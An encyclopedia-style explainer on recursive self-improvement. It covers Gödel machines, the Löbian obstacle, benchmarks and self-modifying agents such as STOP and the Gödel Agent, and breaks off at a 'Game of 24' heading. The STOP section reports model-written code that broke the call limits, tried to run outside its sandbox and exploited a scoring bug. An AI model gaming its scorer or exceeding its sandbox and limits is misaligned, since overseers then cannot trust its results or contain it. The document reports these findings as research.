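# Recursive self-improvement through self-modifying code: what self-referential AI agents do, and whether they could lead to superintelligence

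## What it means for an agent to rewrite its own code

In recursive self-improvement, an AI system changes itself in ways that also make it better at making further changes. Since about 2024, researchers have built programs that attempt this by rewriting their own code. A language model reads the source code of the program that runs it and writes a new version, which then replaces the old one. Long before these programs existed, people asked whether such a loop could continue until it produced superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses the best humans at virtually all intellectual tasks.

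The idea of recursive self-improvement goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) imagined a machine far better than the cleverest person at every kind of intellectual work. Because designing machines is intellectual work, he reasoned, such a machine could design even better ones. He called the result an "intelligence explosion" and the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, leaves this condition out of the quotation, while Connolly, Althaus and Skipper, in *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*, include it.

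The self-modifying programs of the past few years start out far less capable than the machine in Good's argument, which already outdoes people at everything. They often begin as deliberately simple coding assistants, and most of their changes are to a folder of Python files.

### The parts of an agent

A foundation model is a large pretrained neural network that takes in text, returns text and keeps nothing from one call to the next. The ordinary code around it, called the scaffold (or, in some papers, the harness), turns it into an agent. The scaffold builds a prompt from standing instructions, the task and a record of what has happened so far, and sends it to the model. The model's reply may contain a request to use a tool, such as running a shell command or opening a file. The scaffold carries out the request, adds the result to the record and calls the model again, repeating this until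 a stopping rule ends the loop. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) adopts a definition of an agent that includes a model running in a loop with tools and memory but excludes a model that is called once.

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen et al., 2026) describes an agent as a pair (θ, Σ). θ is the model's weights, the numbers set during training, and Σ is the scaffold, which the paper divides into prompts, memory, tools and control logic. Changing θ requires training, which is slow and expensive and alters the model's behaviour everywhere. Changing Σ only requires editing files, and a bad edit is easy to undo.

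Changing the scaffold can make a large difference to what a given model achieves. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that GPT-4 solved 2.7% of the programming tasks in SWE-bench Lite with an early scaffold and 28.3% with a better one. People designed both scaffolds, but a self-modifying agent tries to find such gains by itself.

The easiest parts for an agent to rewrite are its prompts, tools and workflow. The workflow is the order in which the agent does things, such as planning first, or making several attempts and using a second model call to pick the best. These parts are all text or code, so an agent that can edit files can edit them. Another part is the modifying procedure, which is the instructions and code the agent uses to study its past results, choose a change and make it. An agent that can rewrite this procedure too is self-referential.

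Self-modifying agents usually cannot change two parts of the system they run in. One is the outer loop, which selects the agents to modify, scores the results and decides what to keep. The other is the underlying model, including its weights and the code that trains it. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that rewrite their own Python code, but it keeps both parts fixed. It leaves agents that rewrite their training scripts to future work because training foundation models takes so much computing power. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor system in which agents can edit the whole modifying procedure. The model, test data, scoring and number of rounds remain fixed, partly for safety and partly so that an agent cannot raise its score by tampering with the scorer. The paper adds that every real system has some fixed boundary,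 even if it is only the hardware.

In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the critic Eryk Salvaggio (2026) asks what the "self" in "recursive self-improvement" refers to. If the model is frozen, meaning its weights do not change during the experiment, the same network reads the logs and writes the new code in every round, and only the code around it improves.

### Getting better, and getting better at getting better

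In the Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, a coding agent gave itself a better file editor. The starting agent's editing tool could only show or replace a whole file, so to change one line of a thousand, the model had to write out the other 999 again. During the run, the system produced a tool that could show a chosen range of lines and replace a chosen piece of text.

If a human programmer wrote and installed a better code editor for an agent, the agent would fix more bugs, but this would not count as self-improvement. It would count if the agent wrote the editor itself. Even then, the agent would have improved itself only once, which doesn't necessarily lead to further improvements.

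In repeated optimization, a fixed program proposes changes to the agent, tests each one and builds on those that help. One round might add the new editor, another a step for retrying failed attempts, and another a clearer prompt. The agent's scores rise, perhaps for a long time, but the program proposing the changes does not improve. If it started with the clumsy whole-file editor, it still has that editor at the end. Zhang and colleagues ran repeated optimization as a control for the Darwin Gödel Machine, with the starting agent making every modification. The agents it produced improved in the early rounds, but the gains quickly tapered off.

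The process becomes recursive only when the agent uses its new editor to make the next change to its own code. A change that the old agent would have botched by garbling a long file may now succeed. The editor then improves both the agent's ability to fix bugs and its ability to keep modifying itself.

All of these produce a rising score, so the score alone can't be used to tell which has taken place. A better test is to give an early and a late version of the modifying procedure the same starting program and the same number of attempts, then compare the programs they produce. Zhang and colleagues base a measure on this idea in their work on hyperagents.

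The file editor is also a favorable example, because fixing bugs and rewriting an agent are both work on code, so a tool that helps with one will probably help with the other. Zhang and colleagues give poetry as a counterexample, since an agent that learns to write better poems does not thereby get better at modifying its own program. Even within coding, a step that makes three attempts at a bug and submits the best one will raise a benchmark score, but it will help the agent rewrite itself only if the agent also uses that step when rewriting.

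Recursion does not guarantee acceleration. Growth is exponential only if each improvement makes possible another of similar size, and whether it does depends on the thing being improved. LessWrong's entry *Recursive Self-Improvement* contrasts an agent that makes a linear series of improvements with one that improves its ability to improve, and too quickly concludes that each step of the latter yields "exponentially more" than the step before. Suppose an agent's editor spoiled half of all attempted self-modifications. A perfect editor would double the rate of usable changes, but no further editor could double it again. *Recursion Magic*, an essay on the same site, makes a related point about computing. People do use programming languages to write better programming languages, which is a real case of tools making better tools, but the essay doubts that computer science would be very far behind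 today if nobody had invented the mouse.

### The notation

Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Gödel Agent*, put the difference between a fixed improver and a self-referential one into two formulas. For an agent with a fixed learning procedure they write:

π(t+1) = I(π(t), r(t)), where r(t) = U(E, π(t))

Here t counts the rounds. π is the policy, the agent's way of solving problems; for a coding agent, this could be the prompts, tools and workflow it uses to fix a bug. E is the state of the environment, for example a set of bugs with tests to check the repairs. U is the utility function, which takes an environment and a policy and returns a number, and r(t) is that number for the policy of round t, such as the share of bugs it fixed. I is the learning procedure, which takes the current policy and its score and returns the next policy. I has no t because it is the same in every round.

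For a self-referential agent the formula becomes:

π(t+1), I(t+1) = I(t)(π(t), I(t), r(t), g)

The learning procedure now has its own round number. It takes itself as an input and returns a new version of itself along with the new policy. The added symbol g is the goal, such as solving a given set of mathematical problems as accurately as possible. In the running example, π(0) fixes bugs with the whole-file editor, and I(0) rewrites the agent with the same clumsy tool. A fixed learner can give the new editor to π but must keep using the old one itself, while a self-referential learner can also adopt the new editor.

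In both formulas, U computes the score r(t) from the policy alone, without using I. If a change makes the learning procedure better at proposing edits but leaves the policy as it was, the score does not change in that round, and the benefit shows up only if later policies do better. An edit may also raise the score while damaging the learning procedure, so that it looks like progress at first. The Darwin Gödel Machine is tested on coding because self-modification is itself a coding task, and it relies on the assumption that a higher coding score is a sign of better self-modification. That assumption depends heavily on the choice of task, as the poetry example shows.

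U has no round number either, because the test stays fixed however much the agent rewrites π and I. Chen and colleagues base their main distinction on whether the test is fixed. In a survey of 1,250 papers, they use "bounded self-refinement" for improvement against a fixed, external evaluator, and "open-ended recursive self-improvement" only for systems that have no such evaluator and may revise even the criteria for improvement. Nearly everything they surveyed is bounded. Their usage is stricter than the ordinary one, under which an agent counts as recursively self-improving if its changes make it better at producing further changes, whoever sets the test.

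### The two benchmarks

To use coding ability as a proxy for the ability to self-modify, researchers need a way to score coding, and they often use the same two benchmarks.

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report faults in it. Each task is a real issue that someone reported and someone fixed. The agent receives the text of the report and the project's code, and has to edit the files to resolve the problem. In one task, a function in the mathematics library SymPy crashes on the input "(2*x)/(x-1)" because the code uses a variable before giving it a value.

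Each repair is scored automatically with tests the agent does not see. Some tests fail on the original code and should pass once the fault is fixed. In the SymPy task, such a test checks that the function returns the right expression. Other tests already passed and should still pass, which guards against a repair that breaks something else. A task counts as solved only if all these tests pass, and the score is the percentage of tasks solved.

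"Verified" means that people checked the tasks. OpenAI had 93 software developers review 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench, with three judging each task, and discarded 68.3%, mostly because the issue report was too vague or the tests would reject correct solutions. The developers estimated that an experienced engineer would need less than 15 minutes for 196 of the 500 tasks in the final set, and more than an hour for only 45. OpenAI has since stopped reporting scores on the benchmark because, according to its *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, they increasingly reflect how much of the benchmark a model was trained on.

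Polyglot is a set of 225 difficult programming exercises in C++, Go, Java, JavaScript, Python and Rust, taken from Exercism, a website for learning to program. Most require the agent to write a solution from scratch in a single file, so it spends less time searching through a large project than in SWE-bench. Unit tests again determine whether a solution is correct. According to Epoch AI's *Aider Polyglot*, a model on the public leaderboard that fails its first try sees the test errors and gets a second, and the main score is the pass rate after both tries. For the Darwin Gödel Machine, Zhang and colleagues count only the first try and never show the agent the test results. Their Polyglot scores are therefore lower than the leaderboard's method would give and cannot be compared directly with the leaderboard's.

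Running a full benchmark on every new version of an agent is expensive, so most versions attempt only a sample of the tasks. In a sample of 50, each task counts for two percentage points. A model's results also vary from run to run, so a gap of a few points between two agents on such a sample may be due to chance alone.

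## The Gödel machine: rewriting only after a proof

A benchmark score is weak evidence that a rewrite will help with later rewrites. In *Gödel Machines* (2003), Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist at the Swiss AI laboratory IDSIA, proposed a program that relies on proof instead. It may rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite is worth making. The name refers to the logician Kurt Gödel, who in 1931 constructed mathematical statements about their own unprovability. The paper contains theorems but no experiments.

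Schmidhuber preferred proofs to tests because his machine has only one lifetime in which to collect as much reward as possible. Testing how much reward a new program collects in the long run could take that whole lifetime, leaving no time to use the result. A proof can sometimes show in advance whether the new program would collect more than the current one.

### The solver and the proof searcher

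The machine's initial program, p, has two parts that run side by side. The solver receives inputs from the outside world and chooses outputs. It can be any existing program, however poor. The proof searcher looks for improvements to p. In the notation of Yin and colleagues, the solver is the policy π and the proof searcher is the learning procedure I. Both are part of p, so the machine can rewrite both.

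The searcher starts from axioms, which are statements accepted without proof. Some describe the hardware, such as the rule that the instruction counter goes up by one at each step unless the program jumps elsewhere. Others cover the rewards, the resources that computing uses, the ways the environment may respond, and the initial contents of memory, including p itself. The program p can contain a full description of itself without the description going on forever, because a program can print its own text.

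A further axiom defines the utility function, the quantity the machine is meant to maximise. Schmidhuber's standard example is:

u(s, Env) = E_μ[ r(time) + r(time+1) + … + r(T) | s, Env ]

Here s is the content of the machine's memory, Env is the state of the environment, r is the reward at each step and T is the last step of the machine's life. E_μ is the expected value under μ, a probability distribution over what the environment may do. The machine may have only partial information about μ. So u is the expected total reward from now until step T. Any time the machine spends looking for proofs leaves it less time to earn reward.

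To find proofs, the searcher runs many small programs called proof techniques. A proof technique can add a line to a proof only by copying in an axiom, applying a rule of inference to earlier lines, or recording the observed content of some part of memory. This rules out invalid lines, so a finished proof needs no separate check. The technique also writes a candidate program, called switchprog, which would carry out the rewrite.

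### The target theorem

The searcher is looking for a proof of one kind of statement, the target theorem. In words, it is that running switchprog at a given time has higher expected utility than leaving p as it is and continuing to search. In symbols:

u[s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit(t₁) = 1), Env(t₁)] > u[s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit(t₁) = 0), Env(t₁)]

The switchbit is a single bit of memory, where 1 means "switch" and 0 means "carry on". The symbol ⊕ means this bit takes the value shown and the rest of the memory stays the same. The time t₁ is slightly in the future, because checking the proof's last line and making the switch take time. Once the machine has a proof, it sets the bit to 1, waits until t₁ has passed and hands control to switchprog, which may overwrite the solver, the searcher and even the axioms.

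The right-hand side is the value of leaving p alone. Since p includes the searcher, the search would then continue, so this value includes every better program the searcher might find later, allowing for how likely each one is and how long it would take to find. A rewrite that improves on the present solver can therefore fail the test if waiting would probably bring something better.

The global optimality theorem follows almost immediately. If the machine has proved a target theorem, switching now is worth more than waiting, and the value of waiting already covers all the alternatives. The machine therefore can't get stuck by making a small improvement that rules out a larger one it could expect to find. The value of switching is also counted to the end of the machine's life, so it includes all the rewrites the new program will make later. The machine would accept a rewrite that raised rewards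 today but damaged the searcher only if the gain outweighed the damage. For this reason Schmidhuber sees no need for a second program to improve the improver, or a third to improve the second.

"Optimal" here means only that switching is better than waiting, given a particular searcher and a particular set of axioms. A far better program may exist, but if this searcher would need a billion years to find it, it adds nothing to the value of waiting. Schmidhuber also assumes only that the axioms are consistent, meaning that they never lead to a contradiction, but they must also be true for the switch to be an improvement in reality.

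### An example with invented numbers

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a machine has 1,000,000 steps left to run and its solver earns one point every 100 steps. Any switch to a new program takes 1,000 steps, during which the machine earns nothing and the search pauses. The searcher has just written program A, which earns a point every 50 steps. The axioms imply that if the machine doesn't switch to A, the next useful program it finds will be B, after another 100,000 steps of searching. B earns a point every 25 steps.

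A could either delete the proof searcher or keep it. If A keeps the searcher, the search for B continues after the switch.

| Choice | Points before B | Points from B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue searching | 1,000 | 35,960 | 36,960 |
| Switch to A, deleting the searcher | 19,980 | 0 | 19,980 |
| Switch to A, keeping the searcher | 2,000 | 35,920 | 37,920 |

Without any rewrites, the old solver would earn 10,000 points, and both versions of A would earn more. But the version without a searcher would earn less than waiting, so its target theorem could not be proved from true axioms. The version with a searcher would earn 960 points more than waiting, so the machine should switch to it.

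The answer depends on what the axioms imply about the future. If they implied only a 20% chance that the search would find B, and that it would otherwise find nothing, continuing the search would be worth 0.2 × 36,960 + 0.8 × 10,000 = 15,392 points, so even the version of A that deletes the searcher would be worth adopting.

### What the proof requirement costs

Gödel showed that any consistent formal system able to express ordinary arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. Some useful rewrites may therefore have no proof that they are useful, and the machine has to skip them. It also misses any improvement whose proof takes more time or memory than it has. Schmidhuber accepts both points and replies that if a rewrite's usefulness has no proof, "humans cannot do much either". Humans can't prove it either, but they adopt unproved changes to software every day because the changes worked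 when tried.

Schmidhuber has a better reply to a related worry based on Rice's theorem, which says that no general procedure can decide interesting questions about the behaviour of all programs on all inputs. He points out that a machine with a limited life only has to deal with a limited number of events. It also only needs to show which choice has the higher utility, without calculating the exact utility of either.

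Finding the proofs is expensive even when they exist. Schmidhuber's initial searcher divides its time among proof techniques according to their length, with short ones getting far more. He proves that this is as fast as the best technique up to a constant factor, but the constant can be enormous. In a language of 50 instructions, a particular technique 20 instructions long would get about one step in 10^34. A computer running 10^18 steps a second would need some 300 million years to give it a single step. (These numbers are also invented, but the formula is Schmidhuber's.)

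He answers that the machine can also rewrite its searcher, so it can get rid of such a constant once it proves that a faster searcher is better. It can also reuse techniques that have worked before. Both remedies depend on a first success, which the slow searcher has to find without them. Some first proofs could be short. In one of his examples, the best action is to press a lever repeatedly, and the machine only has to prove that it should stop a long set-up phase and start pressing. For harder cases, the designers could add useful theorems as axioms, and the paper ends with the question of which ones to choose.

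Better theorem provers would make proofs easier to find, but they can't make up for false axioms. If an axiom about the environment is wrong, the machine may validly prove that a rewrite is useful and end up worse off after making it. Schmidhuber replies that the axioms can express uncertainty by stating only which probability distributions the environment may follow, and that the machine can add its observations as new facts. This helps when the true distribution is one the axioms allow. But adding an observation doesn't remove a false axiom, and may only contradict it.

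Even uncertain axioms would be hard to write for the coding agents of recent years. To approve the new file editor from the earlier example, a Gödel machine would need axioms from which it could prove that a language model fixes more bugs with that editor than without it, and nobody has a theory of language models precise enough to provide them.

### The Löbian obstacle

In the invented example, the axioms specified how much B would earn. Usually, the machine can't predict which program a later search will find, only that it will adopt the program after proving a target theorem. To count that future rewrite as a gain, it has to show that whatever it later proves will be true.

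A result from 1955 by the logician Martin Löb stands in the way. Take a formal system strong enough to reason about its own proofs, and write □φ for "the system proves φ". Löb's theorem is:

If the system proves □φ → φ, then it proves φ.

The formula □φ → φ means "if the system proves φ, then φ is true". According to Löb's theorem, a system can prove this formula only if it can also prove φ. Suppose φ is "the successor's tenth rewrite is useful". The machine can't approve this rewrite in advance on the grounds that the successor will have proved it useful. The machine itself would have to be able to prove φ, and likewise for every other rewrite the successor might make.

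Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff set out the problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). An agent "tiles" if it can approve a successor of the same design, which can approve another, and so on, like tiles repeating across a floor. According to LessWrong's *Tiling Agents*, the obstacle is that the original agent cannot prove that its successors' conclusions will be true, even when they all share the same axioms.

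The obstacle affects one of Schmidhuber's own examples, in which he suggests that it may be easy to prove the value of doubling the speed of a subroutine in the proof searcher. A faster searcher finds rewrites sooner, but this helps only if the rewrites are good, and the machine can't establish that merely from the fact that it will have proved them good.

Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self reference in self improving space time embedded intelligence*, study agents very similar to Gödel machines and warn of two opposite mistakes in designing them. If the designers add an axiom that everything the system proves is true, including what it proves with the new axiom, the system becomes inconsistent. It can then prove anything, including that a disastrous rewrite is useful. The designers could instead require each successor to use a weaker logic, which its parent can prove sound.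 But the logic then gets weaker with every generation, until the agent can no longer approve changes that are obviously good.

Schmidhuber argues that the machine guards against harmful later rewrites by making the first one only if it is provably useful for all the rewrites that follow. This correctly describes what the proof must show, but it doesn't make the proof easier to find. Löb's theorem reduces the number of rewrites to which the optimality theorem applies, without refuting it.

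Some rewrites may avoid this problem. If a change affects only the solver, and the searcher would still find the same programs at the same times, then the later gains are equal on both sides of the target theorem and the machine may be able to cancel them out. But such a change doesn't make the machine better at improving itself. The problem is most serious for changes to the searcher, the ones that would make the process recursive.

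Another reply is to settle for less than certainty. Schmidhuber notes that in a probabilistic setting a failed prediction need not contradict anything, since the machine never gave it a probability of 1. LessWrong's entry lists later attempts to build tiling agents on probabilistic reasoning. Such an agent has to accept some risk with each rewrite, and small risks can add up over thousands of rewrites.

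### Work towards an implementation

Bas Steunebrink, a researcher in Schmidhuber's group, set out to build a Gödel machine. He and Schmidhuber (2011) report a virtual machine (a program that imitates a computer) that can run the first implementation. In their chapter in *Theoretical Foundations of Artificial General Intelligence* (Wang and Goertzel, 2012), they explain why even this was difficult. Modern programming languages deliberately hide much of a running program's internal state, because self-modifying code is so prone to errors. A Gödel machine needs access to all of its own state, including its continuation, a representation of what the program is about to do next.

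The chapter shows how to provide this access and restates the target theorem in terms of continuations. One continuation waits until time t and then runs switchprog, while the other keeps dividing time between the solver and the searcher. The machine can run both on a copy of its memory until it has shown which is better or time runs out. It must judge them by its present utility function. If it used the one in the rewritten program, it could accept a rewrite that scored highly only because it had changed the function.

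The resulting system, Sleight, lets a program read and change its own code and variables while it runs. In an interview (Muehlhauser 2013, *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming*), Steunebrink said that on an ordinary desktop computer a program had about 50 million opportunities a second to stop and inspect itself. The program could easily cripple itself but couldn't crash the virtual machine.

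The part meant to prove that rewrites are useful was still unfinished at the time of that interview, in October 2013. Steunebrink was writing the formal description of how the system runs, which the proofs would need. He named Löb's theorem as a possible hurdle, and it was unclear how well existing theorem provers would handle proofs about running code that includes the prover itself. He was "not too optimistic" that one could program a Gödel machine, start it and wait for the singularity. He thought people might have to raise such systems more like children, testing and correcting them occasionally.

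### Testing instead of proof

Later systems kept the self-rewriting but replaced the proof with a test. The Darwin Gödel Machine tests each new version of its agent on coding tasks. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues use the scores of an agent's descendants instead of a proof. Schmidhuber and his colleagues had already tested self-modifications in the 1990s, before the Gödel machine. Their success-story algorithm let a learner modify itself, then undid any changes that hadn't been followed by a higher rate of reward.

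Testing doesn't require anyone to write axioms about language models. An agent can install the new file editor, try to fix fifty bugs with it and count the successes, even if no one can explain why the editor helps. But testing doesn't provide the Gödel machine's guarantee that, if the axioms are true, every rewrite the machine adopts will raise its expected utility over the rest of its life, including the effects on all later rewrites.

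## The Gödel Agent: a language model that edits its running program

By 2023, language models could write enough working code to propose rewrites of programs. In *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) wrote a short program that uses a language model to improve other programs, then had it improve itself. A year later, Yin and colleagues built the Gödel Agent, which changes its own code while running.

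### The Self-Taught Optimizer

Zelikman and colleagues call a program that improves other programs an improver. It takes a starting program, a language model and a utility function that scores programs, and returns a new version of the starting program. They wrote the first improver by hand. It gives the model the starting program and a description of the scoring, prompts it for several better versions, scores each one and returns the best.

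An improver is also a program, so an improver can work on it too, as long as there is a way to score the result. That score is the meta-utility:

û(I) = (1/|D|) Σ u(I(u, s, L))

D is a set of tasks, each consisting of a utility function and a starting program, and the sum runs over all of them. In words, the improver works on every program in D, and its meta-utility is the average score of what it returns. If it turns five programs into versions that score 50%, 60%, 60%, 60% and 70%, its meta-utility is 60%. In each round, the current improver receives the meta-utility as the function to maximise and its own code as the program to improve:

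I(t) = I(t−1)(û, I(t−1), L)

The main experiment used a puzzle called learning parity with noise. Each example is a string of ten bits with a label showing whether a hidden subset of the bits contains an odd or an even number of 1s, but some of the labels are wrong. A program has to use these examples to predict the labels of new strings. Averaged over five runs with GPT-4, the meta-utility on fresh puzzles rose during the first three rounds. The model never saw the puzzle while rewriting the improver, so it couldn't tailor the new code to that puzzle. It wrote general search methods, such as keeping the best few versions of a program and building on each.

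Rising scores alone don't show that the improver itself got better, as *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) also notes. Zelikman and colleagues gave the first improver and one of the better later ones the same five new tasks, and the later one did better on all five. Its programs scored 75.1% on logic puzzles known as 3-SAT, against 21.2% for the first improver's, but only 22.1% against 20.6% on an assignment problem. The later improver was therefore better at improving several kinds of program. But it was a single improver, chosen because it had already done well, and none of the five tasks was to improve an improver.

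The meta-utility has the same gap, since it measures self-improvement only through ordinary tasks. In an appendix, Zelikman and colleagues define a score without this gap, which works like flipping a coin that comes up heads with probability λ. On heads, the program works on an ordinary task and receives the score. On tails, it first produces a better version of itself, and another flip determines what that version does. If λ is one quarter, the score reflects a chain of four uses on average, three of them for self-improvement. The experiments use the simpler meta-utility.

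### Stronger and weaker models

With the weaker models GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, an open-weight model, STOP's improver got worse on average over the rounds. Only 3 of the 25 GPT-3.5 runs gained 3% or more. GPT-3.5 often proposed reasonable ideas but wrote code that was too simple or wrong. One of its strategies replaced random pieces of text in the program it was working on, which did little harm to a short puzzle solver but damaged the improver's longer code. Performance declined more gradually with Mixtral, partly because it made mostly harmless changes, such as improving documentation.

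With the original improver, GPT-3.5 scored about 65%, while GPT-4, whose more ambitious programs often ran out of time, scored 61%. A model's skill at the puzzle therefore did not predict whether it could improve the improver.

GPT-4 also wrote code that broke the rules. When Zelikman and colleagues didn't strictly enforce the limits on model calls, programs that ignored the limits scored better, so the improver selected them. In another test, they generated 10,000 rewrites of the first improver and found signs that the new code would run outside its sandbox, a restricted environment for untrusted programs, in 0.42% of GPT-4's rewrites and 0.12% of GPT-3.5's. A written warning didn't significantly change these rates, and the comments in the code usually gave efficiency as the reason. One rewrite scored over 1,000% accuracy because it returned its answers in a form that the scoring code miscounted.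 Raising the measured score without doing what it was meant to measure is called objective hacking, though here the model may have hit the bug by accident.

Zelikman and colleagues say STOP is "not full recursive self-improvement" because the language model stays the same. The loop that starts each round is also fixed.

### Changing a program while it runs

The Gödel Agent is a single Python program that contains both the code that solves problems and the code that rewrites it, and it can change both while it runs. STOP instead uses an outer loop that runs an improver, waits for it to return a new one and then runs that. Yin and colleagues call the Gödel Agent the first fully self-referential agent framework. STOP's improver had already rewritten itself, but the Gödel Agent can also rewrite the code that starts each round and the list of actions available to it.

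The Gödel Agent can edit its program while it runs because of the way Python handles functions. When a program calls a function, Python looks up the function's name and runs whatever code is currently stored under it. A running program can therefore store new code under the old name, and the next call will use it, a technique called monkey patching. The agent finds its current code by inspecting the variables, functions and classes in the program's memory. For example, it can read "solver", the function that answers test questions, have the model write a better version, and replace the old one without restarting.

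Replacing a function that is still running is harder, because the new code takes effect only at the next call. If the main function were an ordinary loop, the agent could rewrite it but would keep running the old version. Yin and colleagues therefore made the main function recursive, meaning that it calls itself, so each round starts with a new call that uses the latest version.

The agent starts with four actions:

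- **Inspect itself:** read its current code from memory.
- **Interact with the environment:** run the utility function to score the current solver.
- **Update itself:** replace the solver, the improvement code or both.
- **Continue improving:** call the main function again.

### The algorithm step by step

Before the first round, the program reads all its own code and scores the starting policy. It then calls the main function with the policy, the code, the score and the goal.

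The main function passes these to a decision function, which prompts the language model for a list of actions. A second function carries them out in order. An inspect action refreshes the agent's copy of its code, an interact action refreshes the score, and an update action overwrites the policy and the code with what the model has written. When the agent continues improving, the main function runs again with the latest policy, code and score. Once these repeated calls end, the main function returns the final policy and agent.

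In one published example, the solver scored 45% on a set of maths problems. The model looked at the wrong answers and listed three likely causes: forcing every answer into a whole number, skipping reasoning steps, and struggling with questions in other languages. It then planned to translate the questions into English first and add a second model call to check the reasoning.

The algorithm adopts updates without checking whether they raised the score. By contrast, a Gödel machine needs a proof for each rewrite, and STOP's first improver at least returns the best-scoring of several candidates. Yin and colleagues write on their project page that the agent rolls back changes that make it worse, but this happens only if the model responds to the lower score by restoring the earlier code. The prompt includes an instruction to go back when a bug persists.

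The prompt also contains an instruction not to change any function's interface and several known techniques to try, including debates between model calls and assigning the calls different roles. The agent therefore starts with some human ideas about how to design agents.

### The comparison with Meta Agent Search

To see whether self-reference helps, Yin and colleagues compared the Gödel Agent with Meta Agent Search, a system whose improver is fixed. Hu, Lu and Clune had presented that system earlier in 2024, in *Automated Design of Agentic Systems*. In it, a meta agent running on GPT-4 reads an archive of earlier agents and their scores, describes an idea for a new agent and writes it as a Python function. It checks twice that the idea is new, tests the agent, makes up to five attempts to fix any errors and adds the result to the archive. Later designs can combine ideas from earlier ones,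 but the meta agent never changes. Hu and colleagues suggested that future work could let the meta agent improve itself.

Both teams tested their agents on four benchmarks. MGSM consists of grade-school maths problems in several languages. DROP tests reading comprehension, MMLU has multiple-choice questions from many subjects, and GPQA has graduate-level science questions.

The Gödel Agent's starting policy was chain-of-thought prompting, which asks the model to reason step by step. Yin and colleagues ran the agent six times on each benchmark, for up to 30 iterations a run. The agent improved itself using a validation set of 128 questions for three of the benchmarks and 32 for GPQA. The researchers then scored the final solver on separate test questions. The solver ran on GPT-3.5, but the more capable GPT-4o wrote the new code. In a second, unrestricted version, the solver could use any method,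 including other models.

The last column of the table gives GPT-4o's scores with a plain prompt and no agent, taken from *simple-evals*, OpenAI's collection of test results. DROP scores measure the overlap between the given answer and the correct one, and the other scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Benchmark | Chain-of-thought, GPT-3.5 | Meta Agent Search | Gödel Agent | Gödel Agent, unrestricted | GPT-4o alone |
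|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MGSM | 28.0 | 53.4 | 64.2 | 90.6 | 89.9 |
| DROP | 64.2 | 79.4 | 80.9 | 90.5 | 83.7 |
| MMLU | 65.4 | 69.6 | 70.9 | 87.9 | 87.2 |
| GPQA | 29.2 | 34.6 | 34.9 | 55.7 | 49.9 |

The restricted Gödel Agent beat Meta Agent Search by 10.8 points on MGSM, well beyond the margins of error. On the other benchmarks it led by 0.3 to 1.5 points, which could be due to chance. A full run cost about $15, compared with $300 for Meta Agent Search.

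Even the MGSM result isn't a clean test of self-reference. Yin and colleagues took the scores for Meta Agent Search and chain-of-thought from Hu and colleagues' paper instead of running those systems again. Meta Agent Search also used GPT-4 to write code, while the Gödel Agent used GPT-4o. The Gödel Agent's lead might therefore come from the newer model, the tools or the prompt. A better control would have been a second Gödel Agent that could rewrite its solver but not its improvement code.

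The 28.0% for chain-of-thought also looks low. LLM Stats' *GPT-3.5 Turbo vs GPT-4o mini Comparison*, a page of collected scores, gives GPT-3.5 Turbo 56.3% on MGSM without any agent, which is more than Meta Agent Search achieved. The prompts and model versions may differ, but the Gödel Agent's winning solver also suggests that something was wrong with the baseline. It asks GPT-3.5 for five answers and returns the most common one. A hand-written agent tested by Hu and colleagues also sampled several chain-of-thought answers and combined them, but scored only 28.2%. The new solver mainly adds instructions to verify each step and to give a whole number. Such small changes in reasoning seem unlikely to explain a gain of 36 points. Some of it may come from how the prompt asks for the answer and how the program reads it.

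Yin and colleagues also compared the agent with 30 independent random samples, which stayed at around 30% on MGSM while the agent's score climbed. They report using GPT-4o for the samples, with the same prompts as the starting policy. Since GPT-4o normally scores about 90% on this benchmark, it is unclear what the comparison measured.

### The unrestricted version

The unrestricted agent scored 90.6% on MGSM, but this is weak evidence of self-improvement. Yin and colleagues found that the gain came mainly from calling stronger models, such as GPT-4o. GPT-4o scores 89.9% by itself, about the same as the agent that called it. The two scores are also almost the same on MMLU.

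On DROP and GPQA, the agent scored about six points higher than GPT-4o alone. The code around the model may have caused this gain, but differences in the prompts could also explain it.

It made sense for the agent to call a better model, since its goal was a higher score and nothing prohibited doing so. But once the solver uses the best available model, the agent can't gain more this way until someone trains a better one.

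### How often self-modification went wrong

Yin and colleagues ran 100 further trials on MGSM to see how often the agent damaged itself. The agent's score dropped at some point in 92% of the trials. Most of these recovered, but 14% of all trials ended with a worse policy than the initial one. In 4% of trials, the program stopped unexpectedly, typically because the agent had broken the code it needed for further changes.

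One published run shows how an edit can go wrong. In the sixth iteration, the agent replaced the language model with a short program that picked the numbers out of a question and looked for certain English words. If it found "sum" or "total", it added the numbers. It would answer 7 instead of 12 if asked how many apples there are in total in 3 boxes of 4. By the 14th iteration, the agent was using the language model again, this time with worked examples and checks. A comment in the code from the 20th iteration contains the meaningless phrase "rabbit-proof syntax tactline".

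The agent also began with four tools that people had written. Yin and colleagues removed them one at a time and ran the MGSM experiment again:

| Removed tool | MGSM score |
|---|---|
| None | 64.2 |
| Error handling | 49.4 |
| Thinking before acting | 50.8 |
| Running code | 57.1 |
| Calling a language model | 60.4 |

Error handling catches a failed action, ends the current sequence and passes the error message to the next round. Thinking before acting lets the model write out an analysis before it changes anything. With either one removed, the agent scored below Meta Agent Search's 53.4%. The other two tools mattered less because the agent could write replacements for them. Its success on this benchmark thus depended heavily on hand-written error handling and on planning before it acted. These tests don't show whether changes to the improvement code contributed anything.

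### The Game of 24

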